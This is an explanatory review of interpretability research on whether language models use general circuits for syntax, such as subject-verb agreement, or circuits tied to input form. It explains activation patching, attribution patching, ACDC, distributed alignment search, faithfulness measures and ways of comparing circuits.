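# Do language models have general circuits for syntax, or circuits tied to the form of the input?

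## What a syntactic circuit is and what it would mean for one to be general

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model of English gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The model learns to do this from training on text. Some of its parts must therefore detect that "keys" is plural and raise the probability of a plural verb four words later. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a subset of a model's parts and connections that accounts for most of its behaviour on a given task. A syntactic circuit is one whose task is to apply a rule of grammar.

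Researchers usually find a circuit by studying a few hundred sentences of one kind. The model may use that circuit wherever the syntactic rule applies, or only in sentences like the ones studied.

### From "keys" to "are"

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. Before a transformer processes text, software splits it into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, and rare words take several. "The keys to the cabinet" becomes five tokens, numbered from zero: "The" (0), "keys" (1), "to" (2), "the" (3), "cabinet" (4). The model predicts the verb that comes next from position 4, the last one.

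The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers), in a table. At this stage, "keys" has the same embedding in every sentence. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces agreement in pythia-1b, a small open model whose embeddings have 2,048 entries each.

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, sixteen in pythia-1b. Each layer takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them rather than replacing them. Each position therefore holds a running total of its embedding and everything the layers so far have added, which is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers can use what earlier layers have added.

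Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from one position to another. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

to the stream at $i$. Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed in training. The weights sum to one. If a head at "cabinet" puts nearly all its weight on "keys", then what it adds at "cabinet" is a transformed copy of the vector at "keys". Elhage and colleagues stress that two separate matters are at work here: which position the head draws on (the weights), and what it carries over (the matrices). Two inputs can agree on one and differ on the other.

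The other component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 8,192 per layer in pythia-1b. Each neuron compares the vector at its position with a stored pattern, and the closer the match, the more of a second stored vector it adds to the stream. A neuron might respond strongly to plural nouns and weakly to everything else.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "cabinet" by a final matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The vector is a sum, so, leaving aside a rescaling step, the score of "are" is also a sum, with one term for each head and MLP block that added something at that position. This means we can separate the contributions of individual components, but only their direct ones. A neuron at "keys" adds nothing at "cabinet" and can affect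 the score there only through a later head that carries its output across. To detect such indirect effects, researchers intervene on the model. For example, they replace a component's activity with its activity on "The key to the cabinet" and check whether the verb changes.

The model's architecture determines what an agreement circuit has to do. At position 4 the stream starts as the embedding of "cabinet", a singular noun. The plural subject is at position 1, and only attention can move its number to position 4. Yao and colleagues therefore list three jobs for a minimal circuit: recognise and store the subject's number, move it to the position of the prediction, and favour the matching verb form there. They found that one head and 18 neurons do most of this in Pythia-1b, out of 128 heads and about 131,000 MLP neurons.

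Researchers define "circuit" in different ways. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, quotes an early definition by Olah and colleagues, in which the nodes are neurons or combinations of neurons. In most later work, the nodes are whole heads and MLP blocks. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, say that they use the term operationally, and that the circuit found depends on how researchers draw the graph, pick the connections and score the result. Two circuits can therefore look identical when listed by head but differ when listed by neuron.

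### Why grammar makes a good test

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the singular noun "cabinet" stands right next to the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "is". The verb agrees with the subject, "keys", and finding the subject takes some grasp of the sentence's structure. A noun that stands between subject and verb, as "cabinet" does, is a distractor (the literature often says "attractor" when its number differs from the subject's). Memorising short word sequences doesn't help either, because any number of words can separate the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet in the hall behind the kitchen are".

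Agreement is useful for studying generality because the rule doesn't depend on particular words. It applies to "keys" and "senators" alike, whether a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. We therefore know in advance what a fully general solution would cover, which we don't know for a circuit that recalls facts, for example.

One of two other phenomena that recur in this research is the filler-gap dependency, which links a phrase to an empty place later in the sentence where the listener interprets it. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", but the place after the verb is empty. With "that" instead of "who", the verb needs an object after it: "The man knows that the teacher liked her". Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, test seven constructions with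 this dependency, including embedded questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared"). Linguists treat these constructions as variants of the same phenomenon, so they are a natural place to look for shared circuit parts.

Negative polarity items are words like "any" and "ever" that are acceptable only in certain contexts. "No student has read any books" is fine, but "The student has read any books" is not. Negation, questions, conditionals and "only" all provide a suitable context, and linguists still disagree about what these have in common. The answer depends partly on meaning, so there is less reason to expect a single mechanism for negative polarity items than for agreement.

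Models are known to handle much of this. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies published up to July 2025. On BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs (two sentences that differ only in the feature under study), the models in those studies averaged 72%, against 50% for guessing. The median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for negative polarity items. Many of those models are small and old by current standards, so the scores are better evidence of which phenomena are harder than of what current systems can do.

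### A short history

Modern work starts with recurrent networks, which came before transformers and read a sentence one word at a time while updating a memory. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained the most common type, the LSTM, on Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural. It erred in only 0.83% of cases, but a control network that saw only the common nouns erred in 4.2%, because simple strategies work in most real sentences. But when four nouns of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, the full network erred 17.6% of the time and the noun-only networks up to 84%.

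A version trained only to predict the next word, as language models are, did worse than chance on the hard cases. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction does not teach this kind of grammar, but within two years other groups had trained LSTM language models that reached near-human accuracy on agreement.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues switched off a network's 1,300 hidden units one at a time and found two with especially large effects. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92% to 48%, while accuracy with singular subjects barely changed. Removing unit 988 mainly affected singular subjects instead, with accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" falling from 87% to 54%. They also identified a unit whose activity tracks whether the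 main subject's verb is still to come. According to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), that unit tracked the main subject-verb link consistently across various constructions.

This looks like a general circuit for agreement, with one large exception. Switching off either number unit hardly mattered when the verb came directly after the subject. Other units, spread over the network, also encoded number, but only that of the last noun. So the network handled distant verbs through a route that tracked sentence structure and close verbs through one that didn't.

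Transformers have a similar split. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson and colleagues (2021) set individual neurons to the values they would have had if the subject were switched between singular and plural, then measured how much the model's preference between singular and plural verbs changed. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the effect grew steadily toward the top layers when the subject and verb were adjacent. When even one adverb separated them, the effect peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of two mechanisms. They also found, across six sentence structures, that the more grammatically similar two structures were, the more of their most influential neurons they shared.

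### Three things "general" can mean

The claim that a model uses the same circuit for "The keys to the cabinet are" and for a quite different sentence could mean any of three things.

It could mean that the same components are active and matter in both cases. It could mean that the components play the same role, for instance that in each case an attention head moves the subject's number to the verb. Or it could mean that the information is interchangeable, so that putting the activity that represents "plural" in one sentence into the other makes the verb plural there too. Each of these can hold while another fails, but papers sometimes conflate them.

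Two circuits can use the same components in different ways. Suppose an attention head retrieves the number of the subject when a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, but the number of the nearest noun when a relative clause does. Counting overlapping heads would make the two circuits look identical, even though the first follows the grammar and the second gets agreement wrong whenever the two nouns differ in number.

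The role can also stay the same while the components that fill it change. Lakretz and colleagues' two units are a clear example. Both hold the subject's number in memory until the verb arrives, one for singular subjects and one for plural, so changing "boy" to "boys" moves the role to a different unit. Yao and colleagues saw a similar change during pythia-1b's training. The role of carrying number to the verb passed from heads in the last layer to one two layers lower, while accuracy on agreement stayed above 94%. Finlayson and colleagues' results for XLNet, a transformer trained on many word orders, may be another example. XLNet's effects had the same profile across layers whether or not the subject and verb were adjacent, which suggested one mechanism, but different sentence structures shared fewer neurons in XLNet than in the other models. However, a similar profile across layers is fairly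 weak evidence of a similar role.

Two circuits can share components, and the roles those components play, but still use different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in four languages in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The same components appeared across languages, but the signals that made heads attend where they did were often specific to one language. This finding concerns only what steers the heads. It makes it doubtful that the information is interchangeable between languages, but only swapping it from one language into another would settle the question.

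Two circuits can produce interchangeable information without sharing the same parts. Kumon and Yanaka point out that different heads and MLP blocks can leave similar content in the residual stream, so a study that looks only at the stream may miss that different parts produced it. The circuits may also use different methods to determine the subject's number. One might track sentence structure, while another might just copy the number of the first noun. After "The keys to the cabinet", both would write "plural" to the stream, perhaps in exactly the same form, and swapping one's output for the other's would succeed. Telling them apart requires a sentence such as "Near the cabinet the keys are", where the first noun and the subject differ in number.

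A measurement can therefore support one of these claims without testing the others. For example, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) scores how much each attention head matters for agreement in each language, then correlates the scores between languages. A high correlation is evidence that the important heads are in the same places, but it cannot show that the model's representation of a plural in a Spanish sentence would have the same effect if inserted into an English one.

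### What can change in the input

To call a circuit general, we also need to specify which variations in the input it generalizes over. The form of the input can vary in at least six ways, all of which have come up in research on circuits.

| What changes | "The keys to the cabinet are" becomes, for example |
|---|---|
| Words and how common they are | "The ledgers to the archive are" |
| Sentence frame | "I think the keys near the cabinet are" |
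| Construction | "The keys that open the cabinet are" |
| Language | "Las llaves del armario están" (Spanish) |
| Script and tokenization | Serbian "Ključevi od ormara su", also written "Кључеви од ормара су" |
| Notation | a formula or line of code with a plural subject marked as such |

A circuit may be general over one kind of variation and not another. In GPT-2, one mechanism handles subjects and verbs separated by one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause. It does not handle adjacent subjects and verbs, though that case seems the easiest to a person.

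The rows are also hard to vary one at a time. Translating a sentence into Russian changes the language, words, script and number of tokens together, so if a circuit then fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which change caused it. Even word frequency is hard to isolate, since rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore compared common and rare words that were all lowercase, single tokens and matched in length, but few studies across languages can be that strict.

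### Three views, and what hangs on them

Researchers have interpreted the evidence in three ways. The first is that circuits are general, so a circuit found in one kind of sentence has the same function in many others. Yao and colleagues argue this for agreement in pythia-1b. The second is that circuits depend on the input, and a single "circuit for the task" is an average over several different ones, as Franco and colleagues' work suggests. The third is that the circuits differ but the underlying mechanism is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for a copying task from common words and from rare words. The two sets of connections differed, yet internal activity from one group of words could replace activity from the other. They attribute much of the apparent difference to the search procedure, which picks one of several equally good subsets of connections.

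The disagreement matters because researchers often assume that circuits are general. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that papers routinely refer to *the* circuit for a task, as though each model had exactly one, even though researchers extracted it from particular prompts under particular settings. Anyone who uses that circuit to correct or monitor a model is relying on the model to use it on inputs that nobody examined.

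Researchers have examined a narrow range of inputs. In Graichen and colleagues' review, 69% of the studies tested only English and 91% included it. BERT, a model released in 2018, supplied 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. Only 19% of the studies used methods that intervene on the model, which are needed to tie a part of it to a behaviour.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for different words. Templates can also mislead, because sentences built from one frame resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with grammar. *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (Kodner and Gupta, 2020) repeated a template-based test that an LSTM had passed, supposedly by representing the structure of relative clauses. The paper applied the test to a model limited to sequences of up to four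 words, and separately to LSTMs that had adapted to sentences with scrambled word order. Neither had access to the structure of relative clauses, but because of these resemblances, both showed the effect meant to reveal syntax for six of the seven sentence types. A circuit found with a single frame may rely on the same resemblances.

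## How syntactic circuits are found and compared

Researchers can choose among several ways to intervene on a model and several ways to score the result, so any claim that two inputs share a circuit depends on how they found and compared the circuits.

### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

The basic method is activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Take "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and suppose we suspect that one attention head carries the subject's number to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which here takes three runs:

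1. In the clean run, the model processes "The keys to the cabinet". We record the gap between the two verbs' scores, which is the score of "are" minus the score of "is".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The key to the cabinet". We record the gap again and save the head's output at "cabinet".
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The keys to the cabinet" once more, but we overwrite the head's output at "cabinet" with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream.

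Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is +5 in the clean run, −5 in the corrupted run and −3 in the patched run. A gap of 5 makes "are" about 150 times as probable as "is". In the patched run, we changed only the output of one head, and the model now prefers "is" even though the sentence still contains "keys". So that head carries information about the subject's number, and the model uses that information to choose the verb.

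Patching can only reveal components whose activity differs between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates those that handle the language. In our pair only the subject's number differs, so an agreement circuit found this way covers only the choice of number. It leaves out the components that predict that a verb comes next, which the model also needs to produce a verb, because they behave alike in both sentences.

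The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Inserting corrupted activity into the clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Inserting clean activity into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If the model needs two components together, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either one is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect.

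Agreement pairs blur this distinction because each sentence has a correct verb, so neither is really corrupt. Moving the head's output from the singular sentence into the plural one both removes evidence for "are" and adds evidence for "is". To test removal alone, Yao and colleagues use mean ablation, which replaces a component's activity with its average over a balanced set of singular and plural sentences.

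### Why finding the information isn't enough

In an older approach, probing, researchers record the model's vectors for many sentences without intervening, then train a simple classifier to tell from a vector whether the subject was singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the vector contains the subject's number, but the model may not use it. For example, the vector at the second "the" in "The keys to the cabinet" might well reveal that the subject was plural, even if no later component uses that vector when the model picks a verb.

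One way to find out is to turn the probe into an intervention. A linear probe amounts to a direction $\mathbf{a}$ in the space of vectors, with singular subjects toward one end and plural subjects toward the other. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, swapped only the part of a vector that lies along such a direction:

$$f^*(b,s) = f(b) + \big(f(s)\cdot\mathbf{a} - f(b)\cdot\mathbf{a}\big)\,\mathbf{a}$$

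Here $f(b)$ is the model's vector for the base sentence, $f(s)$ is its vector for the source sentence, and $\mathbf{a}$ has length one. Only the base vector's position along $\mathbf{a}$ changes.

Across 29 tasks in English grammar, swapping pythia-1b's activations along probe directions shifted the log odds between the two continuations by 3.66 on average. A random direction shifted them by 0.03, and a direction trained to change the output shifted them by 10.74. The last figure overstates the trained direction's advantage, because such a direction can also force arbitrary outputs. A probe's accuracy would not have predicted any of these effects.

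### Searching a whole model

Patching one head is quick, but a search for a circuit has to cover every component, and usually every connection between components too. A connection, or edge, runs from one component to a later one that takes its output as input. Since each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, we can test an edge by giving the receiver the corrupted version of the sender's output while every other receiver gets the clean version. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and each exact test requires another run of the model.

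Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. Let $M$ be the gap between the verbs' scores, $a$ a component's activity on the clean sentence, and $a + \delta$ its activity on the corrupted one. The true effect of the patch and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \delta^\top \nabla_a M$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the gap changes when we nudge each entry of $a$. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, produces this gradient for every component. To get the estimate, we assume that the gap keeps changing at that rate from $a$ to $a+\delta$.

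Attribution patching's gradient-based estimate often differs from the effect of a full swap. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces the error to curvature, whose leading term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the gap. Attention is a common cause. If a head already puts nearly all its weight on "keys", a small change hardly affects that weight and the gradient is close to zero, although a full swap might shift the head's attention elsewhere. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as one of two reasons the method overlooks important components, the other being that large positive and negative effects can cancel. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

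Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to connections. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(x)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted sentences, $x$ is the clean sentence, $L = -M$, and the gradient is with respect to $v$'s input. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model. The scores are rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with exact patching and found a fairly weak correlation, with an $R^2$ of 0.27.

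Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, modified EAP to deal with flat gradients. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several inputs that lie between the corrupted sentence and the clean one:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted sentences. With $m = 5$, the value they chose, the model processes sentences whose subject embedding is 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way from "key" to "keys". A gradient that is near zero at "keys" may be large elsewhere on that path.

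EAP and EAP-IG differed greatly on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and that edge is essential for agreement. EAP-IG gave it a high score. EAP-IG was better at identifying the few dozen edges that matter most, though its estimates were no more accurate overall.

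Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) uses exact patches instead. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with the full model and work backwards from the output. At each component, the algorithm tries corrupting one incoming edge at a time. If $G$ is the full model's output distribution and $H$ that of the current circuit, it removes edge $e$ for good when

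$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher sets. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

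ACDC tests each edge in a model from which it has already removed others, so the circuit it finds can depend on the order of testing. If two edges both carry the subject's number and either one is enough, the algorithm can remove whichever it tests first without hurting performance, but then it has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues report a case in which the order affected the result.

EAP-IG has a different weakness. It scores each edge separately, so the top-scoring edges may not form a working path. On the copying task Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, EAP-IG circuits in models above 160 million parameters recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Hanna and colleagues partly avoid this problem by building the circuit greedily and discarding disconnected parts.

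### Learning a direction to swap

All these methods test whole components or connections. But an attention head's output is a vector that may encode the subject's grammatical number along with much other information, and grammatical number may not correspond to any single entry in that vector.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. The network's weights rotate the pair of input values by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units holds a mix of both inputs. Swapping one unit's value between two examples can therefore give the wrong answer. If we undo the rotation, swap one coordinate and reapply the rotation, the network behaves exactly as if we had changed one input.

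Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. In the simplest case it learns a single direction $\mathbf{a}$ and uses the swap formula above. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only $\mathbf{a}$, so as to minimise

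$$-\sum_{(b,\,s)} \log p_{\mathbf{a}}(y_s \mid b, s)$$

where $y_s$ is the correct verb for the source sentence and $p_{\mathbf{a}}$ is the model's probability after the swap. In other words, DAS looks for the direction along which a swap most reliably makes the model continue "The keys to the cabinet" as though the subject were "key". Researchers then test it on new pairs and report the share of swaps that give the predicted output, the interchange intervention accuracy.

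A perfect DAS score can be misleading about what a model represents. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a version of BERT that classifies whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a part of the vector that behaved in every test like a record of whether the first word implies the second. A further search split this part into two parts that only recorded which words they were. In a second network, trained to compare pairs of objects, the record of whether two objects were equal did not split in this way.

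Swapping the vectors for "keys" and "key" can change the verb form a model predicts because the vector encodes plurality. It can also work because the vector encodes the particular noun, and later components look up the matching verb form. Swapping the vectors for "keys" and "senator" is a better test of whether the model has a representation of number that applies to any noun.

### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

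Researchers summarise the effect of these interventions with a few ratios. Yao and colleagues define two of them for a component or set of components $C$. Let $G^{b}$ be the average gap on the base sentences, always counted in favour of the base sentence's own verb, and $G^{s}$ the same gap on the source sentences. Then

$$\mathrm{Necessity}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

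where $C \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}$ means that we replace $C$'s activity with its average, and $C \leftarrow s$ that we replace it with its activity on the source sentence. Necessity is the share of the preference that disappears when $C$ stops signalling number. Sufficiency compares a swap inside the model with actually changing the subject in the text.

Faithfulness works the other way round, by leaving the circuit alone and corrupting everything else. In Hanna and colleagues' version,

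$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{M_C - M_{\mathrm{corr}}}{M_{\mathrm{clean}} - M_{\mathrm{corr}}}$$

where $M_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{corr}}$ are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted sentences, and $M_C$ is the score on the clean sentence when only the circuit's edges carry clean activity. Some studies keep every output of a selected component clean, which inflates the score.

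The table continues the invented example, with "The keys to the cabinet" as the base sentence.

| Run (invented numbers) | Gap in favour of "are" |
|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet", no intervention | +5 |
| "The key to the cabinet", no intervention | −5 |
| Plural sentence, head's output from the singular sentence | −3 |
| Plural sentence, head's output averaged | +2 |
| Plural sentence, everything outside a larger circuit corrupted | +4 |

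The head's sufficiency is (5 − (−3)) / (5 − (−5)) = 80%, and its necessity is (5 − 2) / 5 = 60%. The larger circuit, which contains the head and the components that feed into it, has a faithfulness of (4 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 90%.

Necessity could be lower than sufficiency here because a backup head contributes more when the first head's signal disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups compensated for about 70% of what researchers had removed. A component can therefore produce most of an effect in normal operation and still seem fairly unnecessary when researchers remove it.

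The head alone would have a faithfulness of zero, because with everything before it corrupted, it would receive the vector for "key" and pass on "singular", leaving the gap at −5. A faithful circuit has to include a complete path from the embeddings to the output, but researchers can measure necessity and sufficiency for a single head. Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency over faithfulness partly because it's hard to say what counts as "everything else" for one component.

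Other studies use the same words for different measures. For Bayat Makou and colleagues, sufficiency is the accuracy of the circuit alone, necessity is the accuracy that remains after they disable the circuit, and faithfulness is a KL divergence. A necessity of 0% is the best possible result on their scale, but on Yao and colleagues' scale it means the component doesn't matter.

A high faithfulness score also doesn't guarantee that the circuit is complete. Some heads make the correct answer less likely, and a circuit without them can match or even outperform the full model. Hanna and colleagues therefore select edges by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts.

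### Comparing two circuits

The simplest comparison counts shared parts. For two circuits with edge sets $E_A$ and $E_B$, the Jaccard index is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}$$

It runs from 0 for no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits, and it works for components as well as edges.

The index means little without a baseline. Two random selections of 2.5% of a model's edges would have an index of about 0.013. Real circuits overlap far more, even for unrelated tasks, because the model uses certain parts for every task. Across the nine tasks that Hanna and colleagues compared, each pair of circuits had a component overlap of at least about 0.25, while the overlap of edges was often only 0.05 to 0.15. We also shouldn't expect two extractions from the same kind of input to reach 1. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction in Pythia-1.4b with fresh examples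 from the same frequency band, the average index was 0.385. For examples from different bands, it was 0.366. Without the first figure, a reader might take the second as evidence that the model handles common and rare words quite differently.

A second way to compare circuits is by where their heads attend. If a head attends mostly to the subject both after a prepositional phrase and after a relative clause, that suggests it plays the same role in both. But attention weights don't show what information the head moves or whether the model's prediction of the verb depends on it. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott used attention patterns to find heads that attend to the preceding token in Pythia models of four sizes, and notes that a causal intervention would be needed to establish what these heads do.

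Trott also proposes five criteria for calling circuits in two models the same. The circuits should have similar effects on behaviour when disabled, emerge at similar points in training, sit at similar depths, connect to other components in similar ways, and have similar weights. Trott considers the effect on behaviour the most important. Within a single model, it's easier to establish that two circuits use the same parts, since head 7 of layer 13 is the same head whatever the sentence. Researchers still need to test what that head does separately for each kind of input.

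Cross-task faithfulness tests whether a circuit found on one task works on another. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, write it as

$$F(A,B) = \frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{(x,\,\tilde{x}) \in D_A} \frac{M^{A \leftarrow B}(x) - M(\tilde{x})}{M(x) - M(\tilde{x})}$$

where $D_A$ is the set of clean and corrupted pairs for task $A$, and $M^{A \leftarrow B}(x)$ is the score on clean input $x$ when only the edges of task $B$'s circuit carry clean activity. Both sentences come from task $A$, and all that moves between tasks is the list of edges. Suppose $B$ is agreement across a prepositional phrase and $A$ is agreement across a relative clause. A high $F(A,B)$ means that the edges found with the first kind of sentence are enough for the second. Researchers often divide by $F(A,A)$, since even a task's own circuit rarely scores 1.

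Hanna and colleagues used this measure to test whether overlap predicts transfer. The correlation between component overlap and cross-task faithfulness was 0.86, but overlap predicted transfer well only when it was very high or very low. For example, a circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and one for matching capitals to countries ("Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania") had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Two versions of the year-comparison task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and their circuits transferred well in both directions.

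The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it cannot detect this asymmetry. The category circuit was much larger, and a larger circuit is more likely to contain the components used in another task. Transfer only from a large circuit to a small one is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than transfer both ways.

The fourth comparison swaps activity between the two conditions. For example, we could take the vector that represents a plural subject in "The senators who met the judge", insert it at the matching point in "The key to the cabinet", and check whether the model now prefers "are". This directly tests whether the information is interchangeable, but we have to decide which positions match, and that gets harder as the sentences grow less alike.

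| Comparison | Sense of "general" it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of components or edges | Same components | Whether the shared parts matter, and what they do |
| Similar attention patterns | Same role, in part | What the head carries, and whether the verb depends on it |
| Cross-task faithfulness | Same components, and that they suffice | Whether each part plays the same role in both tasks |
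| Swapping activity between conditions | Interchangeable information | Which parts produced the information |

Overlap doesn't settle the question of shared components, because it counts every edge equally. Two circuits may share hundreds of edges that any task would use and differ in the one that carries grammatical number. They may also share only a few edges that account for nearly all of the circuits' effect on the model's output, which is why Kisako and colleagues warn against taking low overlap to mean that circuits are independent. Overlap is even weaker evidence on the other two senses, since a list of edges doesn't show what information passes along them.

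Researchers need to combine several tests to show that a head plays the same role in both kinds of sentence. They can intervene on the head in each kind and check whether the verb changes in the same way. They also need distractor nouns that differ from the subject in number, to rule out the possibility that the head simply copies the number of the nearest noun.

### Choices that change the circuit

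Researchers must choose what to put in place of a component's normal activity, such as zeros, an average, or activity from another sentence. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on small transformers built to run a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance. ACDC recovered that circuit perfectly when they used zeros but did poorly when they used activity from other inputs. In ordinary language models, many researchers advise against zeros because a component may never output zero in normal use, and the model can break for reasons unrelated to the task. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the corruption method or the metric could lead to different interpretations.

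The choice of corrupted sentence also affects which components the search finds. Replacing "keys" with "key" changes only the noun's number, while replacing "keys" with "senator" also changes the noun itself, so the search will pick up components that respond to the difference between objects and people.

Studies of agreement also use different metrics. Yao and colleagues use the difference in log probability between two verb forms, and Kisako and colleagues use the difference in raw scores, which is equivalent. Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all verbs that agree with the subject and subtract those of all verbs that don't. Probabilities exaggerate some effects and hide others. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a word's score might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer score differences,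 but a patch that only damages the model tends to shrink the difference between the two verbs' scores, which looks like a loss of number information. A patch that reverses the sign of the difference, as in the invented example, is harder to explain as damage.

The threshold determines the circuit's size. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values of $\tau$ for each model, and found that moving one step from the value they chose made circuits two to three times larger or smaller. Their transfer results changed by at most 5.5 percentage points, so the choice affected structure far more than function in that study. But the choice can also distort transfer results. When Kisako and colleagues first kept the top 2.5% of edges for every task, circuits for spelling out a formula in words could also do some arithmetic. This transfer shrank when they kept only as many edges as each task needed to reach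 a faithfulness of 0.85, probably because 2.5% was more than an easy task needed.

Averaging can hide differences between sentences, because an edge's score is usually its mean effect over hundreds of examples. If the model uses one head for half of the sentences and a second head for the rest, both may end up in the circuit, although no sentence uses both. A head that matters in only a few sentences may fall below the threshold. Yao and colleagues average the gaps between clean and corrupted scores and then take the ratio. Kisako and colleagues take a ratio for each example and then average, which lets a few examples with a tiny gap distort the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues also make a single decision per edge for all positions in the sentence, so their circuits don't show whether an edge matters at the subject or at the verb.

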